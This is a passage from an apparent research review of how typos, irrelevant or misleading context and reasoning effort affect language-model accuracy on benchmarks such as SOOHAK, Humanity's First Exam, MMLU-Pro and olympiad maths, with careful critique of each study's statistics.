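| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7 → 77.2 | 78.0 → 78.5 | 68.5 → 76.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in eight of the nine cases, but in two of those the gain was less than a percentage point. Each average is based on about 170 to 210 claims in each form, so those two differences could easily be due to chance. The larger gains are more convincing and show that reasoning can still help after the numbers change.

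It is harder to say whether the gain grew or shrank. On the original true claims, reasoning raised Qwen's score by 1.6 points and DeepSeek's by 5.8, but lowered Gemini's by 11.2. These figures exclude false claims, so Gemini's loss may partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "false". Aarnes and Setty suggest that the reasoning models sometimes overthink, building long arguments against claims that the evidence supports.

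Reasoning reduced the models' sensitivity most clearly on claims that stayed true when a range replaced an exact figure. With reasoning, the accuracy drop shrank from 22.1 points to 7.8 for Qwen, from 14.1 to 8.2 for DeepSeek and from 38.8 to 9.8 for Gemini. All three were also more accurate on the changed claims with reasoning than without it, so the smaller drops don't merely reflect a lower starting score. Recognizing that 25% is compatible with "between 20 and 30 percent" takes a small extra step, which a model can take when it writes out its reasoning.

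One of the largest losses in the study is poor evidence about the models' reasoning. The researchers hid numbers behind "#" symbols and counted the resulting claims as false. Without examples in the prompt, no model labelled more than 26% of these claims correctly. But a claim with a missing number is arguably neither true nor false, and the models tended to treat the symbols as placeholders and reply "true". When the prompt included a labelled example of each kind of change, the accuracy of Qwen without reasoning rose from 16.4% to 67.6%. Much of its earlier failure therefore seems to have come from not knowing the labelling rule.

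### Letter puzzles with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles made of letters, so they knew exactly which problems were in the training data.

The puzzles use two operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row. The model writes the intermediate string before the final one, as a very simple chain of reasoning.

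In one experiment, the training data contained three combinations: rotate twice, rotate then shift, and shift then rotate. The test used the missing one, shifting twice, which turns APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on the familiar combinations but only 0.01% of the time on the new one, even though they had practised shifting as both the first and the second step. On the new combination, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

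Another experiment produced the opposite mistake. Models that had trained only on rotating and then shifting had to shift first and then rotate. Their final answers were always correct, but the intermediate strings were always wrong. This is possible because the order makes no difference to the result:

APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN (rotate, then shift)

APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN (shift, then rotate)

The models reached the right answer using a method learned in training instead of the one given in the question, so a benchmark that grades only final answers would have given them full marks.

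Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of reasoning reproduce patterns from the training data and become fragile when a question departs from them. Their results fit this, but the training data was also very narrow. In the first experiment, whenever a puzzle began with a shift, a rotation came next. A model could therefore learn "after a shift, rotate" instead of "do whatever the second instruction says", and nothing in training would have corrected it. The models were able to learn unseen combinations when the researchers added examples of them to the training data. A share of about 0.015% was generally enough for the models to start generalising quickly.

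The paper also offers a mathematical argument, in the form of an upper limit on the average error on test questions:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one question, n is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training data, from 0 when the two have the same distribution to 1 when they don't overlap at all. A combination that never occurred in training has no overlap, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. Since the error can't exceed B, the formula allows every possible result for entirely new combinations and therefore doesn't predict failure.

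How far this result applies to large models depends on the breadth of their training as well as their size. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models with up to 14 billion parameters, and report that reasoning again worked less well the further a question lay from the training data. But commercial models learn from text describing a huge number of procedures in many combinations, so they have had much more opportunity to learn to follow steps in the order given. GPT-5.4, for instance, lost only 3% on average when Golikov and colleagues made it decode scrambled problems. It may have practised similar puzzles, but that result is hard to explain if the model can only repeat combinations it has seen. The letter puzzles are best read as showing that a model can write plausible steps without having learned the general rule. They don't measure how often current commercial models do so.

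### Humanity's First Exam

Most tests of new versions start from school or competition mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks that most people find easy. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related tasks. Some prompts are text only and others include an image. For example, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

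The researchers began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, and expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts. From the pilot they identified 23 skills, such as simple arithmetic, following a formatting rule, and manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. They then wrote new seed prompts, the starting points for the families. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The final benchmark covers 20 of the skills.

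The researchers also kept a candidate seed only if at least one of 20 attempts at it was wrong, with four attempts from each of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). This rule removes questions that have become too easy, but it also makes the exam an unfair sample of elementary questions. Models are probably more reliable on everyday tasks than their scores here suggest. Some questions also qualify by chance. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it would still have a 46% chance of qualifying.

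#### High accuracy, lower consistency

Kelly and colleagues evaluated 18 models. The table gives the results for the best five.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | 100% |
| family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Family pass@4 gives credit for some success within a family, while family pass^4 requires consistent success "across both repeated runs and closely related variants". Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The 12 models that the paper highlights all score at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so nearly every model can do nearly every kind of task at least some of the time. However, the weakest of the 12 scores only 18.6% on family pass^4.

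Random slips might account for the whole gap in the top five's results. If each attempt succeeds independently 96% of the time, four in a row will succeed about 85% of the time (0.96⁴). At 98%, the figure is about 92%. Both figures are very close to the reported scores.

However, the calculation assumes that a family needs only four correct answers, one for each prompt, and the lowest of the five models' scores, 80.5%, seems too low for that. With an error rate of 4%, 16% of the families would contain an error if every error fell in a different family. The score could then be no lower than 84%, or 82% if the true accuracy were 95.5% and had been rounded up. Unless the two averages weight the prompts differently, the measure must require more than four correct answers. Four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, 16 in all, would fit both the name and the description.

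If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in about 52% of families (0.96¹⁶), and one with 98% accuracy would do so in about 72%. The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must cluster in relatively few families.

#### Is the cause the variant or the task?

Clustered errors could mean that a model is sensitive to the variant, failing one version of a task while solving the others. They could also mean that the whole family of four prompts is hard for the model, which makes random errors on all of them. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 75% in each of two hypothetical families.

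| | Chance of success on each prompt | Average pass^4 on single prompts | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad variant | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Random slips | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 32% | 1% |

The model fails the strict test on both families but almost certainly succeeds at least once on each. Family pass@4, family pass^4 and the gap between them therefore can't distinguish the two families. As with reliable@k, comparing family pass^4 with pass^4 on single prompts would separate random errors from differences between the prompts.

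One version of a problem may be harder than another. For example, 15 mugs in a picture are harder to count than 5. This matters here because visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with visual perception tasks than with text and symbols. If a model misreads the image, it can reason correctly from the wrong facts.

The exam provides less evidence about the kind of change that templates make, because general arithmetic has only three families, or 12 prompts. Small differences between models are also uncertain, since a family pass^4 of about 86% on 136 families has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

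According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release in November 2026. Google is also asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to keep the benchmark up to date. If Google adds these questions, scores could fall without any model becoming less reliable, so comparisons over time will need a fixed set of prompts.

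### Problems that have no answer

A change can also make a problem impossible to solve. If a model still answers 18 when the baker question no longer gives the number of trays, it has filled in the missing number from memory or by guessing.

SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark from 2026, tests this with much harder material. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, 64 mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch and had to confirm that they had worked without AI. It has 340 problems at graduate and research level, and another 99 that contain a contradiction or lack a necessary assumption. On the flawed problems, a model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw.

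No model reached 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5, an open model, came closest and beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the Qwen3 models scored below 3%. On the valid research problems, Gemini 3 Pro led with 30%, while GPT-5 scored 26% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10%. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores on the valid problems without a comparable improvement on the flawed ones. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact scores may be out of date.

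The difference in rankings suggests that solving problems and noticing flaws in them are partly separate abilities. Training may encourage this separation. If nearly every practice problem has an answer, and the model earns a reward only for finding it, then giving an answer is always a better strategy than questioning the problem. SOOHAK describes detecting flawed problems as a target that current models don't directly address.

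But the flawed problems aren't altered copies of the valid ones, so the results don't show how a model's response changes when a solvable problem becomes unsolvable. The Decoder describes the flaws as intentional but also reports that reviewers flagged the problems during quality control. If expert authors made these flaws by mistake, some may be very hard to spot, and a model could miss them because it doesn't understand the mathematics well enough. With 99 problems, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

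A cleaner test would pair each flawed problem with a repaired version that differs in as few words as possible. A model would earn credit for a pair only if it solved the repaired problem and found the flaw in the other. This would exclude problems the model cannot solve even when repaired. It would also deny credit to a model that calls every problem flawed, which would otherwise score 100% on the flawed set. Running each pair with little and with much reasoning would show whether more reasoning also helps the model recognise flawed problems.

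## What does irrelevant context do to reasoning?

Prompts often contain text that a model doesn't need, such as an old conversation or an irrelevant search result. When models answer with little or no reasoning, this text usually has little effect on average accuracy, because it makes some questions harder and others easier. Reasoning models tend to write shorter chains of reasoning after unrelated text, and they lose accuracy on hard problems. The shorter reasoning probably causes some but not all of that loss.

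### Three kinds of added text

Each sentence below could come before the baker problem (4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold) without changing the correct answer, 18.

| Kind of text | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | Vorp kelid trunx mabdo. | Whether extra text matters at all |
| Meaningful but unrelated | The ship reached Lisbon in May with 200 barrels of salt. | Whether the model can set aside a different subject |
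| Related but misleading | Last week, the bakery next door burned one roll in six. | Whether the model can resist using a tempting fact |

A model misled by the detail about the bakery next door might subtract 8 burnt rolls from the 48 and answer 10. Meaningless text contains nothing a model could mistake for part of the problem, so any effect must come from the text's presence or length.

Related text is the hardest of the three to use fairly because it can change the correct answer. If the sentence said that this baker had burned one roll in six, the correct answer would be 10 and the new prompt would be a problem variant. Researchers who write misleading text therefore have to check that the original answer still holds.

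### Stable averages, unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues used meaningless text for their main tests. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that were common English words, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each context in a separate message before the question. They took 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Eight models answered every question 20 times in each condition.

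The main runs used no reasoning, or the lowest available effort for models that always reason, so the results belong in the "little reasoning" row of the four-cell comparison.

The table shows each model's largest result on any of the four datasets, in percentage points. Instability is the average change in a question's success rate in either direction. Worst-tail Degradation is the average fall in success rate among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both are corrected for sampling noise.

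| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest Instability | Highest Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

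GPT-5.5's average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions fell by 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3 had the most severe failures. Its average accuracy on GPQA fell by 3 points, but its success rate on the 19 worst-affected questions fell by an average of 53 points.

The highest Instability, 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, mostly reflects improvement. The net rise was 8.5 points, so gains account for about 11 of the 13.6 points. It is odd that random letters help a model with graduate-level science, but the result shows that high Instability is not always harmful.

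Most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total movement.

Two of GPT-5.4's replies show how a flip can happen. The model had to choose the value of 22 / 2 + 9 from ten options. Without context, it began its reply with 19, then worked out that 11 + 9 = 20 and corrected itself. With context, it also began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Context helped on another question, which asked for the vowel with no vertical axis of symmetry but included consonants among the options. GPT-5.4 chose Z without context and E, the correct answer, with it.

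In both replies to the sum, the model named an option before doing any working. The prompt encouraged this by asking for an answer and a brief explanation. Some of the instability may therefore come from making models commit to an answer too early. A model that reasons first would have a chance to catch the mistake.

To classify the errors, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong replies from GPT-5.4 on questions where context had changed the success rate by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro questions where the success rate fell, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. On SimpleQA, nearly all were false facts. The context contained neither numbers nor facts, so the model can't have copied these errors from it.

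### Can anyone predict which questions will change?

Random letters tend to disturb different questions in different models. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each question's success rate changed, then correlated these changes for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also listed the tenth of questions that the context harmed most in each model. On MMLU-Pro, the overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.09, where identical lists would score 1 and random lists about 0.05.

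Measurement noise, which can hide a real correlation, doesn't explain this result. When the researchers split one model's replies into two halves, both halves showed changes on largely the same questions. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models on MMLU-Pro would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. The model's uncertainty was a better predictor. Questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without context tended to change more when context was present, though the correlation was modest (0.21). Uncertainty did not predict whether a question would get easier or harder.

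These results make the problem hard to screen for. A developer can't remove a fixed list of fragile questions, and a test on one model is a poor guide to which questions another model will miss. But a second model is unlikely to be thrown off by the same context on the same question, so comparing answers from two models might catch some of these errors, though the study did not test this.

### More natural text, and more of it

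Because people rarely paste 10,000 tokens of random letters into a prompt, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages, and conversations in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same dataset. All three caused both Instability and Worst-tail Degradation.

The conversations caused the most Instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task. Random letters caused the worst tail failures on MMLU-Pro but the mildest on SimpleQA, so no one type of context was always the most harmful. The affected questions overlapped somewhat between types of context, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. So for a given model, some questions are more fragile than others regardless of the added text.

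Even 10 tokens of random letters had a noticeable effect. GPT-5.4's worst failures kept getting worse as the context grew to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100 tokens. Longer contexts also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short context may therefore miss questions that fail in a long one.

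Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less stable. In a separate test with 1,000 tokens of context, the version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions had a Worst-tail Degradation of 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model. But its accuracy was also 20 points higher, which left more room for a drop. Qwen3.5-9B is better evidence, because further training raised its Worst-tail Degradation from 13.7 to 21.3 points while raising its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

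### How unrelated text shortens reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad maths problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt labelled the plays "old data" and marked where they ended, so it was clear that they could be ignored.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Accuracy drop | Change in reasoning tokens |
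|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 9.8 points | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 6.7 points | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 5.7 points | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 4.0 points | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 2.5 points | −14% |

A drop of 2.5 points on 400 problems could be due to chance, but all five models lost accuracy and reasoned less. The losses are larger than most of the average changes that Zhang and colleagues found. The contexts were over six times as long as theirs and the problems needed far more steps, so either difference could explain the larger losses. In a further test that ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, most of the loss came from the medium and hard problems.

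In one of the study's two other conditions, the model had already answered an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. This produced the study's largest cut in reasoning, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334 (74%) for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA. However, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote about 3% more on the olympiad problems.

In the other condition, the prompt contained two independent problems. Accuracy fell even on the first problem, by between 6.8 and 14.5 points in the four models with separate scores. The explanation Golikov and colleagues gave for their series of AIME problems, that models attend too much to their earlier solutions, cannot account for this drop, because a model working on the first problem has no earlier solution to attend to. Something else must also lower accuracy when problems share a prompt.

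Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model had found a candidate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 reasoning tokens per problem and first stated a candidate answer after 797. With Shakespeare in the prompt, it wrote 2,375 tokens and reached a candidate after 698. The reasoning before the candidate shrank by 12%, while the reasoning after it, which the model used to check its answer, shrank by 36%.

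The model could have checked its work less because it had written a more convincing solution. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Without Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. This rose to 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a second check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also became rarer. The earlier reasoning was the same each time, so the added text itself was making the model more likely to stop.

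Irrelevant context also made the model report more confidence. Qwen3-32B rated unfinished solutions from the runs with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. It gave the highest confidence rating to 41% of them without the plays and to 85% of the same solutions with 16,000 tokens of the plays. This higher confidence may help explain why the model stopped early, though some other change inside the model could have caused both.

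The shortening seems to be mainly a problem of extended reasoning. With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's output on MATH-500 shrank by 53% with its thinking mode on and by 19% with it off. The researchers also tested several versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and two of them supply the four-cell comparison:

| | Alone | After Shakespeare | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
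| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 91.2 | 89.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 95.2 | 93.2 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning gain | 4.0 | 3.4 | |

Most of the gain survives here, but after a long unrelated conversation it shrinks to 1.7 points, because the Think version loses 3.0 points and the Instruct version only 0.7. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning version is more sensitive to irrelevant context, since the two versions differ in training and a score on 500 problems is uncertain by about 2 points at this level.

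### Does the shortening explain the lost accuracy?

In the table of olympiad results, the five models rank in the same order by how much their reasoning shortens as by how much accuracy they lose. The shorter reasoning may cause the loss of accuracy, but five models is a small sample, and the added text could be both shortening the reasoning and harming it in other ways.

Other results fit the pattern less well. Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning on GPQA by 74%, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, presumably because much of what it cut was unnecessary checking. When the same questions followed Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66% and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. The drop in accuracy depends on which reasoning a model leaves out as well as how much.

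If the shortening were the only cause, making the model reason for longer should restore its accuracy. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that two models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The models then continued reasoning, with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed.

| | Gemma 4 31B: accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3.5-27B: accuracy | Tokens |
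|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 9,240 | 74.5% | 28,771 |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 6,252 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| Extra check, plays kept | 68.3% | 8,058 | 68.5% | 18,191 |
| Extra check, plays removed | 71.8% | 10,301 | 69.3% | 19,865 |

With the plays still in the prompt, Gemma regained about 60% of its lost tokens but only 23% of its lost accuracy. With the plays removed, it regained most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the added text makes checking less effective as well as shorter. However, accuracy differed by only 3.5 points, or 14 problems, between the two versions of the check, and removing the plays also made Gemma check for longer. Qwen's result is less informative because its reasoning never got close to its normal length.

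Fine-tuning came closer to separating reasoning length from accuracy. The researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 on examples that included irrelevant text, so that it would reason for as long as usual. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the model's reasoning was then 98% as long as without it, up from 71% before the training, but the accuracy drop on MATH-500 only shrank from 3.1 points to 2.3. After a long unrelated conversation, reasoning recovered to 91% of its normal length, but the accuracy drop grew from 5.4 points to 6.3.

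At least on these problems, the model was less accurate than normal even when it wrote a normal amount. One possible reason is that it had learned to write more without learning to check its work better, since imitating the look of careful reasoning is easier than finding a mistake.

Asking for more effort had mixed results on the olympiad problems. When prompted for the most thorough reasoning possible, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more after the Shakespeare text, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-27B wrote slightly less, and its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%. Both accuracy changes are small enough to be due to chance, but neither supports the idea that accuracy simply rises with length.

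A more direct test would do the opposite and shorten the reasoning a model writes when it sees only the problem. Researchers could cut that reasoning off at the length the model uses when Shakespeare's plays come before the problem, then ask for an answer. If accuracy fell as much as it does with the plays in the prompt, the shorter reasoning would be enough to explain the loss. If accuracy fell less, the difference would measure the harm the plays do in other ways.

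### Text that looks useful

A set of tests from January 2026 compared random text with text that looks useful but isn't. It covered seven reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The tasks came from 11 datasets in four areas: answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social bias), and using tools to help customers. Each of the 2,766 questions came with three distractors, which the models saw separately:

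- 100 random documents
- 20 random chats between people and AI models
- a "hard negative", meaning text that appears relevant but doesn't help

The retrieval datasets already had hard negatives. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to write long passages on the topic of the question that echoed common mistakes without changing the correct answer. Automatic checks removed 2.7% of the questions because the passage altered the problem or gave away the answer. Some of the remaining passages may still have made a question ambiguous.

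The largest reported loss was 80%, but each model's overall result is the harmonic mean of its 11 scores, which a single very low score can drag down. If a model that scored 50 on every dataset falls to 2 on one of them, its ordinary average drops by 9%, to 45.6, but its harmonic mean drops by 69%, to 15.7. So if the 80% is a relative fall in the harmonic mean, it doesn't imply that the model lost most of its ability on most tasks.

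Hard negatives generally did the most harm. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a harmonic mean of 49.4 with random chats, 45.5 with random documents and 41.6 with hard negatives. It scored lower with hard negatives than with random documents on eight of the 11 datasets, and higher on the other three.

When the researchers grouped the distractors by how similar they were to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning got longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not make the output longer, so the extra reasoning probably came from their content. The models appear to have used extra tokens to examine text that seemed relevant, and they sometimes used that text in their reasoning. This fits the baker example, where a fact about burnt rolls seems more relevant to the calculation than a fact about a ship in Lisbon.

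Another experiment added irrelevant statistics to simple sums. A small Qwen3 model attended much more to the statistics when it got a sum wrong than when it got it right. Golikov and colleagues' analysis did not include this comparison between correct and incorrect solutions. However, the errors could have caused the extra attention rather than resulted from it.

The effects of similarity and misleading content are also hard to separate in these tests, because many of the most similar distractors were written to cause mistakes. Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with proofs of olympiad maths results, which share a subject with the problems but weren't designed to mislead. Accuracy barely changed, going from 64.0% with the plays to 63.5% with the proofs for gpt-oss-120b, and from 67.8% to 68.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning was slightly shorter with the proofs. Irrelevant text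 on the same subject as the question may therefore do little extra harm unless it also suggests a wrong approach or answer.

The two sets of results show that accuracy can drop whether reasoning gets shorter or longer. Unrelated text led models to stop checking too early, while misleading text led them to reason for longer and made some of that reasoning go wrong. Counting reasoning tokens is therefore not enough to tell whether a distractor has reduced accuracy.

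The January tests also included several remedies, applied to three of the open models. Instructions to find the relevant material first rarely helped. Methods that automatically rewrite or organise the prompt made little difference, partly because they rely on language models that the same distractors can mislead. Fine-tuning on example answers usually made the models worse.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. The most successful version rewarded the model both for answering correctly and for identifying the helpful passage among the irrelevant text. With hard negatives, it raised Qwen3-30B-Thinking's harmonic mean from 41.6 to 44.4, compared with 42.3 when only correct answers were rewarded. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved far more, from about 6 to 25.6, but a starting mean of about 6 suggests that at least one score was close to zero, so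 much of the rise may come from one or two datasets. The training also improved accuracy on prompts without distractors.

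## Does more reasoning make a model less sensitive to the prompt?

More reasoning usually raises accuracy on both original and changed prompts, but it doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive to the changes. It helps most with mistakes that a model can catch by checking its work, such as a wrong sum. It does little when the prompt itself is damaged, and it makes answers worse on some simple questions that contain tempting distractions.

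### The same model with less and more reasoning

Three studies tested models with less and with more reasoning, on both original and changed prompts. Some models reasoned at a chosen effort level. Others wrote out their steps following an instruction in the prompt, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Model and levels of reasoning | Change to the prompt | Drop with less | Drop with more | Gain on original | Gain on changed |
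|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, without and with chain of thought | Typos, deleted stopwords or extra spaces | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no and high effort | Keyboard noise | 9.3 | 14.7 | −0.3 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no and high effort | Character swaps | 5.0 | 8.7 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o, without and with chain of thought (GSM8K only) | Character swaps | 2 | 20 | 48 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, no and high effort | Irrelevant text | 2.1 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
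| GPT-5.5, no and high effort | Irrelevant text | −0.3 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low and high effort | Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The first row comes from *Brittlebench*, the next three from Zhu and colleagues and the last three from Zhang and colleagues. Wherever reasoning helped on the original prompts, it also helped on the changed ones. The drop from the original prompts to the changed ones was smaller with more reasoning in three rows and larger in four, but several of these differences are too small to mean much.

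#### Claude Opus 4.5 on damaged words

The *Brittlebench* comparison is the largest of the three. Across 83,870 questions, chain of thought gave Claude Opus 4.5 the right answer 3,413 times when the model had failed without it, and a wrong answer 1,454 times when the model had succeeded without it. Damaging the prompts lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without chain of thought and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The second drop is smaller by 0.41 points, or about 15%. (The paper gives 17%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

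The 0.41-point difference is statistically significant, but most of it is expected because accuracy starts closer to 100% with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, the damage cut the odds of a correct answer by 28%. The same proportional cut with chain of thought would have lowered accuracy from 93.02% to 90.55%, a drop of 2.47 points. The observed drop was 2.38 points, so greater robustness can explain only about 0.09 points of the difference.

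The comparison also includes only questions for which the software could extract an answer in both conditions. In the main tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost between 4.3 and 6.5 points to the same three kinds of damage, about twice as much as here. Part of the gap may come from the averaging, since the main tests weight the six benchmarks equally and this comparison pools all the questions. But if damaged prompts lead to more answers that the software can't extract, excluding those questions hides some of the harm.

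To check whether damaging the prompts also made the reasoning worse, the researchers had GPT-5 rate each chain from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness and similar qualities. The average was about 89 on the original prompts and roughly 2 points lower on the damaged ones, and chains that led to correct answers tended to be rated higher. However, GPT-5 was told the correct answer before it rated each chain, so it may have given lower ratings to chains that were heading towards a different answer. The drop in ratings could therefore mostly reflect the drop in accuracy.

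#### GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o on typos

High reasoning effort did not help GPT-5.4 on the clean questions Zhu and colleagues used, so they could not test whether a gain survives changes in the prompt. When the prompt contained typos, the model did worse at high effort than with reasoning switched off. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, because a long chain carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

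The results for the separate benchmarks are less uniform. These are the drops under keyboard noise, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | No effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 11 | 19 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 16 | 8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6 | 23 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4 | 9 |

On PIQA, high effort halved the drop. HellaSwag accounts for most of the overall difference, and without it the average drops would be 10.3 and 12.0 points. Each figure is based on only 100 questions. If the samples were independent, the 5.4-point difference between the average drops would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The real margin is probably smaller because the same questions recur, but the result still needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

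The "no effort" setting probably did not stop GPT-5.4 from reasoning. The model scored 97% on clean GSM8K problems at that setting, while GPT-4o scored 42% when it had to answer directly and 90% when it could write out its steps. GPT-5.4 was most likely working through the problems in its visible reply, so the comparison is probably between some reasoning and a lot of it.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that keeps its gain from reasoning but becomes more sensitive to the prompt. On GSM8K problems with character swaps, chain of thought still raised its accuracy by 30 points, but the accuracy lost to the swaps rose from 2 points to 20. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because GPT-4o got only 42% right without chain of thought and so had fewer correct answers to lose, and because some swaps alter numbers, which reasoning can't undo. On the other three benchmarks, chain of thought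 reduced GPT-4o's average drop under keyboard noise from 9.7 points to 5.7. The study's evidence on whether reasoning amplifies the damage is therefore mixed, and its general claim that it does is based mainly on one model.

#### Irrelevant text at four effort levels

When Zhang and colleagues put random letters before MMLU-Pro questions, average accuracy hardly changed at any effort level, so changes on individual questions are more informative. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from none to low, which used only about 130 reasoning tokens per question, sharply reduced both Instability and Worst-tail Degradation. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation further for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

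Accuracy follows a similar curve. With the irrelevant text in place, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with no reasoning, 87.3% at low effort, 89.0% at medium and 89.2% at high. A small amount of reasoning provides most of the benefit for getting stable answers to questions like these.

Chain of thought had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

| Dataset | Instability without | Instability with | Worst-tail Degradation without | Worst-tail Degradation with |
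|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

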